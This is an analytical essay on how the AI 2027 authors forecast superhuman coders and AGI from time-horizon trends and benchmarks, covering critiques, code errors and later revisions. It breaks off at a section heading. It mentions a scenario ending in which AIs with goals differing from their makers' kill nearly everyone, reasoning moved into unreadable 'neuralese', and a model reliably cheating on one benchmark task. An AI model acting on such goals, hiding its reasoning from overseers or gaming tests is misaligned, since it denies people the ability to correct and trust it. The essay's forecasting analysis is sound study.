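# How the AI 2027 authors forecast AGI from the progress of reasoning models, and how they revised the forecast

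## What AI 2027 predicted and the part that reasoning models played

*AI 2027* is a forecast, written as a story, of how AI might reach and pass the human level. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it online on 3 April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In his 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, he anticipated chain-of-thought reasoning and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT. His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had worked on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, handled the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging.

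Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and wrote another. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. Several supplements explain the reasoning behind the numbers. One estimates when AI will automate coding, and another estimates how long it will then take to reach superintelligence.

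### Reasoning models, time horizons and two kinds of "most likely"

The AIs in the story descend from large language models. A developer first trains such a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then trains it further to be useful. A reasoning model has learned, through reinforcement learning (RL), to work through a problem in steps before it answers. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model towards the behaviour that scored well. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can grade the attempts by comparing an answer with the correct one or running tests on the code. OpenAI's o1, released in full in December 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, were prominent reasoning models when the authors were finishing their text. Developers can also use RL to train agents, which take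 many actions in a row, such as browsing, editing files and running programs.

AI 2027 measures progress in agents by their time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a given success rate. For example, an AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour. METR found that the time horizon for coding tasks had a doubling time of seven months from 2019 to 2024 and four months since then. AI 2027 assumes that growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

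AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group later named this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. In a forecast of when AGI will arrive, the mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that it will have arrived. Suppose someone gives 10% to the years up to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over the decades after. The mode is 2027, but the running total does not pass 50% until 2029. AGI forecasts usually have this shape because progress can be much slower than expected but only a little faster.

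### The story, and the training it assumes

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company about three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025, OpenBrain and other companies sell agents that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected agents at this stage to score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. When they wrote, OpenAI's Operator scored 38% on OSWorld, and a typical skilled non-expert scored 70%. These predictions were short extrapolations from existing products and methods.

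Late in 2025 OpenBrain finishes Agent-1, a model "great at helping with AI research". AI 2027 gives three reasons for this strength: the company aims for it, its own code makes good training data, and coding lends itself to the automatic feedback that makes RL work. By early 2026 Agent-1 lets OpenBrain make a week and a half's worth of algorithmic progress in one week, which AI 2027 calls an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier covers only better algorithms and data, which the authors take to be about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power ("compute"), which automated research does not speed up in the same way. A tenfold multiplier therefore makes overall progress about five times as fast.

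AI 2027 bases its forecast through the end of 2026 mostly on extending straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. It warns that later developments are much less predictable, because from 2027 the AIs begin to change those trends themselves.

Agent-2 arrives in January 2027. OpenBrain trains it almost continuously by RL on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks, and pays people billions of dollars to record themselves solving long tasks. Every day the company updates the model on data that the previous day's version generated. These methods were familiar in April 2025, but their scale and the never-ending training were not. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human research engineers, but it is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right lessons from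 them. It triples the pace of algorithmic progress. China steals the model in February, which makes the AI race closer.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* forecasts a superhuman coder (SC), Agent-3, in March 2027. The forecast relies on two inventions, one of which is "neuralese", a replacement for the written chain of thought. A reasoning model of 2025 can sustain a long line of thought only by writing it down, and each token, or piece of a word, holds about 17 bits of information. The model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers, and feeding it straight back into the model could convey over 1,000 times as much information. Researchers at Meta had tried this in 2024, but as far as the authors knew, no leading company used it in its best models. They guessed that it slowed training too much for the gain, since a computer can process known text all at once but must work out neuralese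 one step at a time. They forecast that the gain would outweigh the slowdown by April 2027, but allowed that the first AIs to automate research might still reason in mostly faithful English.

In the other invention, iterated distillation and amplification, OpenBrain spends extra compute to get better answers from a model, by letting it think longer or by running many copies and keeping the best attempts. It then trains a new model to reach the same answers with less compute, and repeats the cycle. DeepMind's AlphaGo had mastered Go in this way, and versions of the method already worked on mathematics and code with checkable answers. AI 2027 conjectures that by 2027 models will also be able to judge less checkable things, such as the quality of a piece of work, well enough for the cycle to work on those too.

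In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress only quadruples, because coding is only part of research. OpenBrain therefore has the copies build new training environments for the skills they lack. In these environments, a thousand copies receive a few hundred chips and a research challenge, and they are scored on how impressive their progress is. By September this training produces Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain makes a year's algorithmic progress every week. Superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, follows by December. In one ending, the company races on and its AIs, whose goals differ from their makers', later kill nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and people keep control.

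In the scenario, then, RL on long tasks drives progress from 2025 to the superhuman coder, and it was also the basis for the forecast's date. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled Kokotajlo's view when the group began writing in 2024. To Kokotajlo, AIs already seemed very good at most things other than long-horizon agency, the ability to stay on course over many steps and correct mistakes. Developers had hardly scaled up training for this, so he thought a few more orders of magnitude might be enough. He also saw no benchmark that, on its current trend, would take until much after 2027 to reach its ceiling. This was a reasonable bet in 2024, but training on that scale was untried, and no measurement then available could show how many orders of magnitude were needed.

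### From superhuman coder to superintelligence in a year

The claim that superintelligence follows coding automation within months rests on a separate calculation in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which assumes a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027 and no growth in training compute after that. An SC must do coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder, and the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers on 5% of its compute. The next stage is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which does the best researcher's whole job at the same speed and in the same numbers. It is followed by a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the company's median researcher, and finally by artificial superintelligence (ASI).

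For each gap, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help, then divides that time by the speedup from AI.

| Milestone | Research speedup | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) | Median date from the simulation | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5x | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25x | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
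| SIAR | 250x | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000x | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The authors estimate that humans would take a median of about 3.5 years to get from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). They give a 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR, which would make the gap zero. They give a 25% chance that it lacks skills that new training environments could teach without more compute, which would take humans about two years. They give a 30% chance that the environments would need much more compute and a 30% chance that the obstacle is scientific, and either would take about five years. The scientific obstacle is directly relevant to reasoning models because tests can grade code, but there is no equally quick test of whether research is important, so RL may need new methods.

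Now the speedup. When the superhuman coder arrives, research runs at five times the human pace, so a year's worth of human work takes about ten weeks. By the time the SAR arrives the pace is 25 times, and the same work takes two weeks. The authors let the multiplier climb exponentially between these values as the gap closes. Over the whole gap such a climb is worth a constant multiplier of about 10:

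calendar time = (3.5 years ÷ 5) × (1 − 1/5) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.35 years

That is roughly four months, the same figure as in the April 2025 text of the story, which Manuel, an Effective Altruism Forum user, copied there with Kokotajlo's permission. The later gaps would take humans far longer to close because the forecast assumes diminishing returns. It puts the total research needed for an automated median researcher at 10 years' worth and for an SAR at 15, an increase of half. The jump to SIAR is twice as large, so the total must grow by half twice, from 15 years to about 34, which leaves 19 years of work. With speedups rising from 25 to 250 times, those 19 years of work also take about four months.

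The multipliers are the weak part of this calculation. For the SC, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster while experiments still take time to run. They then guess how much further abundant coding labour would stretch the available compute: 1.5 to 3 times from concentrating it on the most urgent project, 1.2 to 2 times from running smaller experiments, and the same from catching bugs and stopping failed runs early, among other gains. The product is 5.8, which they round down to 5. The same procedure gives 417 for the SAR. They found this too high and preferred two estimates based on small surveys, which came out at 26 and 24. That may well be the better judgment, but it means they got the 5 from a method they rejected when it gave an answer they did not believe. The simulation also treats the multipliers as certain, so its error bars are too narrow, even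 though the 80% interval for ASI already runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Four professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch put the step from SC to SAR at 0.55 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3.

### The objection from computing power

Many critics accept that AI could write all the code but still doubt the predicted speedup in research. They argue that researchers learn by running experiments, which need chips, and that more AI programmers would not mean more chips. One version of the argument borrows Amdahl's Law from computer science: if 10% of the work can't be sped up, the whole can't go more than ten times faster.

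The authors reply that the law assumes a fixed list of tasks. An AI that chose much better experiments would learn more from each one, and could more than double the pace of research even if experiments took as long to run as before. They add that the multipliers already allow for scarce compute. One estimate for the SAR starts with human researchers sped up 30 times, so each has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. From informal polls, they judge that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 40% of their present pace, and they extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth. (Their formula actually gives 26%, but the slip is harmless.) Thirty times the speed at 22% of the pace gives only about 7x. The rest of the 26x comes from having more copies and from each being as good as the best human.

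The argument therefore depends heavily on research taste. The evidence that better researchers get much more out of the same compute is a survey of eight friends of the authors who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely by its best people would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median people, with about 3.25 times due to taste alone. High salaries for top researchers also support this claim. But in the story, taste is also hard to train, because feedback comes slowly and data are scarce. The reply to the compute objection therefore works well for the SAR and beyond, but much less well for a superhuman coder with ordinary taste, for which the authors estimate only a 5x speedup.

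A related dispute is whether the process, once started, speeds up or fizzles out. Economists of AI measure this with *r*, the number of times the value of AI research labour doubles with each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is above 1, each improvement comes sooner than the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland work with a median of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report on takeoff speeds they draw on, had a best guess of 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch, thought *r* was probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for compute and data. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that such estimates mostly measure how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results, and so undercount abilities that the old algorithms could not have reached with any amount of compute. This is a fair point about measurement, but it does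 not by itself justify a median of 4. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### What the authors believed in April 2025

None of the authors was confident in the 2027 date. According to the text that Manuel copied, their median forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030, and their modes from 2027 to 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. The story is set earlier than these medians partly because Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when the group began drafting, and, as Lifland told AXRP, moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. The timelines and takeoff supplements came late and mainly explained the authors' reasoning rather than determining the plot.

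Kokotajlo's AGI forecast moved later after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. He had held a median of 2027 since December 2022, and in February 2025, with o1 and R1 already out, he changed it to 2028. His main reason was the "benchmarks and gaps" argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing for the timelines model. According to this argument, an AI that tops the benchmarks may still be some way from doing the real job, and each remaining gap takes time to close. He added that the pretraining slowdown, meaning the disappointing returns from training ever larger models on text, had probably made him receptive to it.

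Lifland, by contrast, moved his forecast earlier. His median for AGI was 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 by the middle of that year. In December 2024 he moved it to 2032, because early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates than he had expected and because AIs had scored higher than he expected on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks with human experts for comparison. By April 2025 his median was 2031. The two variants of the finished model gave 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland's own estimate was 2030, since the model might be missing something, and he added one more year for AGI.

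The two men probably updated differently because they started from different expectations. Kokotajlo had counted on developers scaling up agency training, so a successful reasoning model mostly confirmed an assumption behind his 2027 median, but he had not expected the pretraining slowdown. Lifland had expected slower progress than the RE-Bench scores showed. Between mid-2024 and April 2025, the gap between their medians shrank from eight years to three.

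## How the April 2025 model turned recent progress into a date

The forecast date for the superhuman coder (SC) comes from a model by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, a Harvard student who worked part-time at METR. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods. One extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the task length an SC must handle. The other starts from a benchmark of AI research engineering and adds up the time needed to get from there to real work at an AI company. In both, Lifland and Jurkovic gave each uncertain quantity a range and repeated the calculation many times with randomly drawn values to get a spread of dates.

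### What METR measured

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster. Skilled people did the tasks first, and the time they took set each task's length. The researchers then gave the tasks to models released between 2019 and 2025 and fitted a curve to each model's success rate at different lengths. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, the curve crossed 50% at a task length of about 50 minutes, which is the model's 50% time horizon. Its 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

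The faster growth since 2024, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months instead of seven, rested on only six models.

The tasks are tidier than most real work. A computer scores all of them, few can be ruined by a single mistake, and none involves working with other people. Kwa and colleagues found that AIs did worse on the messier tasks in the set, although they improved on those about as fast as on the others. They also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as the people who maintained it. An AI with a one-hour horizon may therefore only be able to do work that takes an experienced employee much less than an hour.

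### Extending the trend

Lifland and Jurkovic started from the 80% horizon of 15 minutes, because an SC has to be reliable. They disagreed widely about how long the horizon must become. Lifland thought that an AI that could do six-month projects at a real company could probably automate its coding. Because METR's tasks were tidier than real work and its human testers were slower than the best engineers, he raised the requirement to 10 years on METR's scale, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. He noted that METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might overtake people at much of the work long before its horizon reached 10 years. All these figures are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year.

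They judged the current doubling time to be 4.5 months, weighing the long, well-supported seven-month trend against the recent 3.5-month one. Their 80% interval ran from 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays the same, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

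These numbers are enough for a rough forecast, before any further adjustments. Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours means multiplying the horizon by 80,000, which takes about 16.3 doublings. Jurkovic's 1.5 months is about 250 hours, or 10 doublings. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the total for Lifland's threshold is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 37 months

| Assumption about growth | To Lifland's 10 years | To Jurkovic's 1.5 months |
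|---|---|---|
| 7 months per doubling | 114 months | 70 months |
| 4.5 months per doubling | 73 months | 45 months |
| 4.5 months, then 10% shorter each time | 37 months | 29 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference adds 28 months to the forecast if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, but only eight months on the superexponential curve. The shape of the curve therefore affects the forecast more than the threshold does, even though the two forecasters disagreed far more about the threshold.

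The full model adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and takes off about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released. It also lets AI speed up research along the way. In Lifland's median case, algorithmic progress, which is half of all progress, goes from 1.1 times its normal pace to 8.5 times when the SC arrives. In the published code this cuts the remaining time roughly in half. Counting from April 2025, the 73-month case then ends in about July 2028 and the 37-month case in about December 2026. The median of Lifland's simulation, August 2027, lies between them. (A coding error, which the group disclosed in December 2025, made the speedup too strong.)

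### The argument from agency training

Progress in reasoning models affects this calculation through the doubling time and the shape of the curve. Lifland and Jurkovic cited the faster trend since 2024 as evidence for superexponential growth, and scaled-up agency training as a possible reason for it. They took this explanation from Kwa and colleagues, who suggested that developers had used RL to make models better agents. If such training lengthens the horizon with less compute than pretraining does, fast growth could continue. But the training might instead provide a "one-time boost from picking low-hanging fruit", after which growth would slow again. On balance, Kwa and colleagues expected agency training to speed up the trend.

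This argument is better evidence for a short doubling time than for a shrinking one. If developers found a more efficient kind of training in 2024, the horizon should grow faster for as long as they can scale that training up, but each doubling won't necessarily be easier than the last. The choice of tasks is another reason for caution. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that RL works best on tasks that can be scored automatically, so METR's tasks may show more of the benefit of RL than ordinary work would.

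Lifland and Jurkovic supported the shrinking doubling time with an analogy to people. Someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month project, whereas going from one day to two seems harder. They admitted that the analogy might not carry over to AIs, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

Errors in the starting point matter much less than errors in the trend. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR in March 2026 put the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 20 minutes. Starting there instead of at 15 minutes would bring Lifland's threshold forward by less than two months, whereas a doubling time of 3.5 months instead of seven would bring it forward by almost five years. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, found that the time a task takes humans tracks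 its difficulty for AIs well overall, but with a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which the forecast starts. The forecast also extends far beyond the measurements. METR's longest tasks took humans about 30 hours, and Lifland's threshold is more than 600 times as long. Even in October 2026, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) followed METR's rule of leaving out models with 50% horizons above 16 hours when fitting the trend.

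### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method because it lists what METR's tasks leave out, whereas the first method raises the threshold to allow for all of it. The second method begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster or fine-tuning a small language model. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the tasks, dropping one because an AI could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. On those five, the median human expert scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude had the best AI score, about 0.6, which it reached by making several attempts and keeping the best. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve.

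They estimated when AIs would reach a score of 1.5 by fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores, which gave a date in 2026. The curve's ceiling can't be estimated from early data, so they assumed it was about 2. They then adjusted the result using their own judgment. Lifland's 80% interval for saturation ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench could do well-defined eight-hour tasks involving about 500 lines of code. The forecasters listed seven gaps between this and a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of AI progress.

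| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Coding projects that take people weeks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
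| Specialisation | Do the exact work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as fast, in 30 times as many copies | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The simulation then shortens these totals by letting AI speed up research as the gaps close.

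Trends in METR's data and in the price of running models support the estimates for time horizon and cost. The other estimates are much rougher. For feedback loops, Lifland guessed how many months of progress an AI would lose if it could not check its attempts against a score. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real tasks are even harder to evaluate, and then by 10% to 50%, because an AI that had closed the earlier gaps would already have many of the skills. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to calculate the resulting range, 0.8 to 45 months, and kept it because it seemed about right.

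The forecasters also gave all-things-considered dates, which allow for events outside the model such as wars and recessions. The table shows the medians for the SC, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
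| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

### Why FutureSearch came out later

FutureSearch roughly agreed with Lifland about RE-Bench and expected the time-horizon gap to close sooner than he did. Its later date comes from the other gaps, which METR's trend does not directly measure. In *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 – Not So Fast* (2025), Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch called feedback loops the biggest point of disagreement. Developers train models with feedback from human raters, models that imitate those raters, or automatic tests. Schwarz argued that if a software project takes a person six months, researchers will need about as long to produce training examples or check the results, so an AI can hardly learn such work much faster.

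The RE-Bench data support this concern. AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and much of their success came from repeatedly adjusting a first attempt. An AI that works this way may do much worse when it has no score to check. Lifland partly agreed, writing that progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work had been smaller than he would have expected.

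Schwarz gave other reasons too. He thought that changing 20,000 lines in a very large codebase is a different kind of task from making a small change, and that models might need new training methods to do it. He expected the price of running a model of a given ability to fall about tenfold a year, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic relied on an estimate of fiftyfold. He also suspected that teams of agents would have trouble dividing up work and communicating. He added about a year for factors outside the forecasting model: government intervention, a crisis such as an invasion of Taiwan, and companies making mistakes or pursuing other goals.

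Lifland and FutureSearch were both guessing about AIs that did not yet exist. They used the same method, but FutureSearch's median was four years later than Lifland's, so the method alone does little to determine the date.

### Titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. His main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, then infinitely many doublings take

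4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in January 2029, whatever the starting horizon. AIs that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks in April 2025 would need 36 more doublings to reach Lifland's threshold than AIs that started at 15 minutes, but on this curve they would get there only eight months later. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the median date for the SC moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

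Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, answered that the test shortens the starting horizon but should also lengthen the doubling time. In their view, doublings get easier because the AIs become more capable, not because time passes. An AI with a much shorter horizon should therefore take much longer to double it, and the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years. This is a good answer to the test, but it does not explain why doublings should get 10% shorter, and no measurement supported that figure. At 5%, Lifland's threshold would be 51 months away instead of 37, and at 15% it would be 28 months away.

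Titotal also objected that the model treated the 10% as certain. When Lifland gave it a range in May 2025, his median moved by only a month. Whether the curve should have received 45% of the probability matters more. Titotal showed that two curves with three adjustable numbers each could fit METR's data about equally well, although one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that many curves fit, and that the recent speedup was not strong evidence for theirs.

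They nevertheless concluded that they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, as Kwa and colleagues had also argued, and no exponential curve reaches infinity in a finite time. In April, Lifland and Jurkovic had mentioned this idea only in a footnote, and doubted it. Lifland added that long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these skills should improve at many long tasks at once.

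Both arguments are about long horizons, but the April model could start shortening the doubling times at a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition was that the shortening would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and he accepted that the curve was "too aggressive at low time horizons". If it began only at one month, his 10-year threshold would be about 65 months away instead of 37. Titotal's objection to the curve therefore undermines the early date from the time-horizon method, even for someone who expects superexponential growth eventually.

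Another complaint concerned a graph that the group had published with *AI 2027* and shared on social media. It showed a curve rising through METR's data towards an SC in 2027, but the model had not produced that curve. The caption said that each doubling took 15% less time than the last, instead of 10%, and a later check found that faulty code had drawn a different curve from the one the caption described. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had cited new models that landed near the curve as support for the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised, but noted that the model's central path was lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked even better beside it. The graph misled readers about how the group had made the forecast, but the forecast dates did not depend on it.

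Titotal's test of running the model backwards did affect the dates. The model implied that AI had sped up past research much less than the authors believed, and its superexponential curve did not match the older time horizons. Lifland and Kokotajlo traced both problems mainly to the coding error in the research speedup. With the error fixed, the superexponential curve fitted the past well, though they admitted this was partly luck. This fix and other corrections, many prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

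A 30% chance still supports the authors' main claim, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They defended publishing the model by arguing that people must plan around some date, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This defense is reasonable, but 2027 was no longer the central estimate in the corrected model.

The dispute about the curve affects the benchmarks-and-gaps method less, because the method's time-horizon stage covers only about five doublings. But titotal found that the simulation used the forecasters' own date ranges instead of the fitted RE-Bench curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had served no purpose, and blamed a lack of time. Without that step, the method depends mainly on the estimated gaps, and FutureSearch's total for the gaps was almost twice Lifland's.

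## Why the forecasts moved later, from May 2025 to January 2026

In the nine months after *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI later by about two and a half years, and Lifland moved his by about three and a half. The AI Futures Project later collected their forecasts and reasons.

| Date | Forecaster | New median for AGI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 (from 2031) | Corrections to the April model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
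| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 (from 2028) | Broad agreement with Ryan Greenblatt's reading of GPT-5 and of progress in 2025 |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | December 2030 | Results of the finished model |

Some of these reasons are mistakes in the forecasting that the group would have had to correct however AI progressed that year. Others are new information about AI. Correcting the mistakes had the larger effect.

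### Corrections to the April model

Peter Johnson's criticism prompted the first corrections in May 2025. According to an appendix Lifland added to his and Jurkovic's forecast, the corrections moved Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder (SC) from August 2027 to February 2029 under the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 under the benchmarks-and-gaps method. The most likely year moved less, from 2026 to 2027 under the time-horizon method, while under benchmarks and gaps 2027 and 2028 became about equally likely.

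Most of the delay came from accounting for diminishing returns. The April model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast from then on. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Lifland therefore switched to a rule from Davidson's takeoff model, in which each doubling of total research effort to date brings the same amount of progress. If ten years' worth of research has been done so far, the next step of progress takes ten more years' worth, and an equal step after that takes twenty. AI still speeds up progress, but harder problems offset part of the gain. This change added 13 months to the time-horizon method's forecast and 8 months to the other method's.

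Lifland also made superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones, which partly addressed the objection that titotal raised a month later. This change moved the time-horizon method's forecast five months later. Slower expected growth in staff and compute moved the benchmarks-and-gaps forecast about six months later but didn't change the time-horizon median.

The code error that titotal found affected how AI's speedup of algorithmic progress climbs from 1.1 to 8.5 in Lifland's median case. Lifland and Jurkovic meant the part above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to the SC, the factor should then be

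1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The code applied the same procedure to the whole factor, which gives

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

In the simulation, an AI halfway to the SC therefore tripled the speed of algorithmic progress, when it should have less than doubled it. Fixing this moved the median under the time-horizon method about nine months later, from February to November 2029.

### The developer trial

The first important piece of news also concerned how much AI speeds up programmers before it can replace them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers. The developers worked on 246 tasks in mature software projects that they had known for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could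 use AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The trial showed that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up. This matters for the forecasts because outsiders can't directly observe how much AI speeds up work inside the AI companies, and employees' own estimates are one of the few sources of evidence. The trial does not show that AI slows down programmers in general, because these developers knew their projects very well and had less to gain from help than a newcomer would, and the tools were soon out of date. Lifland cited the slowdown as one of his two reasons for moving his forecast to 2033.

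### Greenblatt's reading of GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reviewed the year's progress in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought it plausible that a large scale-up of RL would by then have produced 50% time horizons of eight hours. Companies did scale up RL, but no such jump followed. The time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. The faster growth in 2025 could have been a one-time bump from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, with growth since then closer to the old rate.

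Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. At that rate, an 80% horizon of one month was four years away. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require the horizon to double every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. After AI reached a one-month horizon, he expected it to need about two more years to do all research engineering, and another three to eighteen months to do all AI research.

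He lowered his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, but his probability for 2033 only from 50% to 45%. The 2033 figure fell less because steady progress in 2025 was also evidence against a plateau soon after GPT-4. He mainly came to think it less likely that RL would bring a sudden leap.

Kokotajlo recommended the analysis and agreed with its direction, but his median of the end of 2029 was much earlier than Greenblatt's. They again differed mainly on the shape of the curve. By Greenblatt's account, Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as the 170-day trend before the time horizon reached one month, while Greenblatt gave 10% to 15%. Greenblatt also thought there was a larger gap than Kokotajlo did between one-month benchmark tasks and real research engineering.

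### The AI Futures Model

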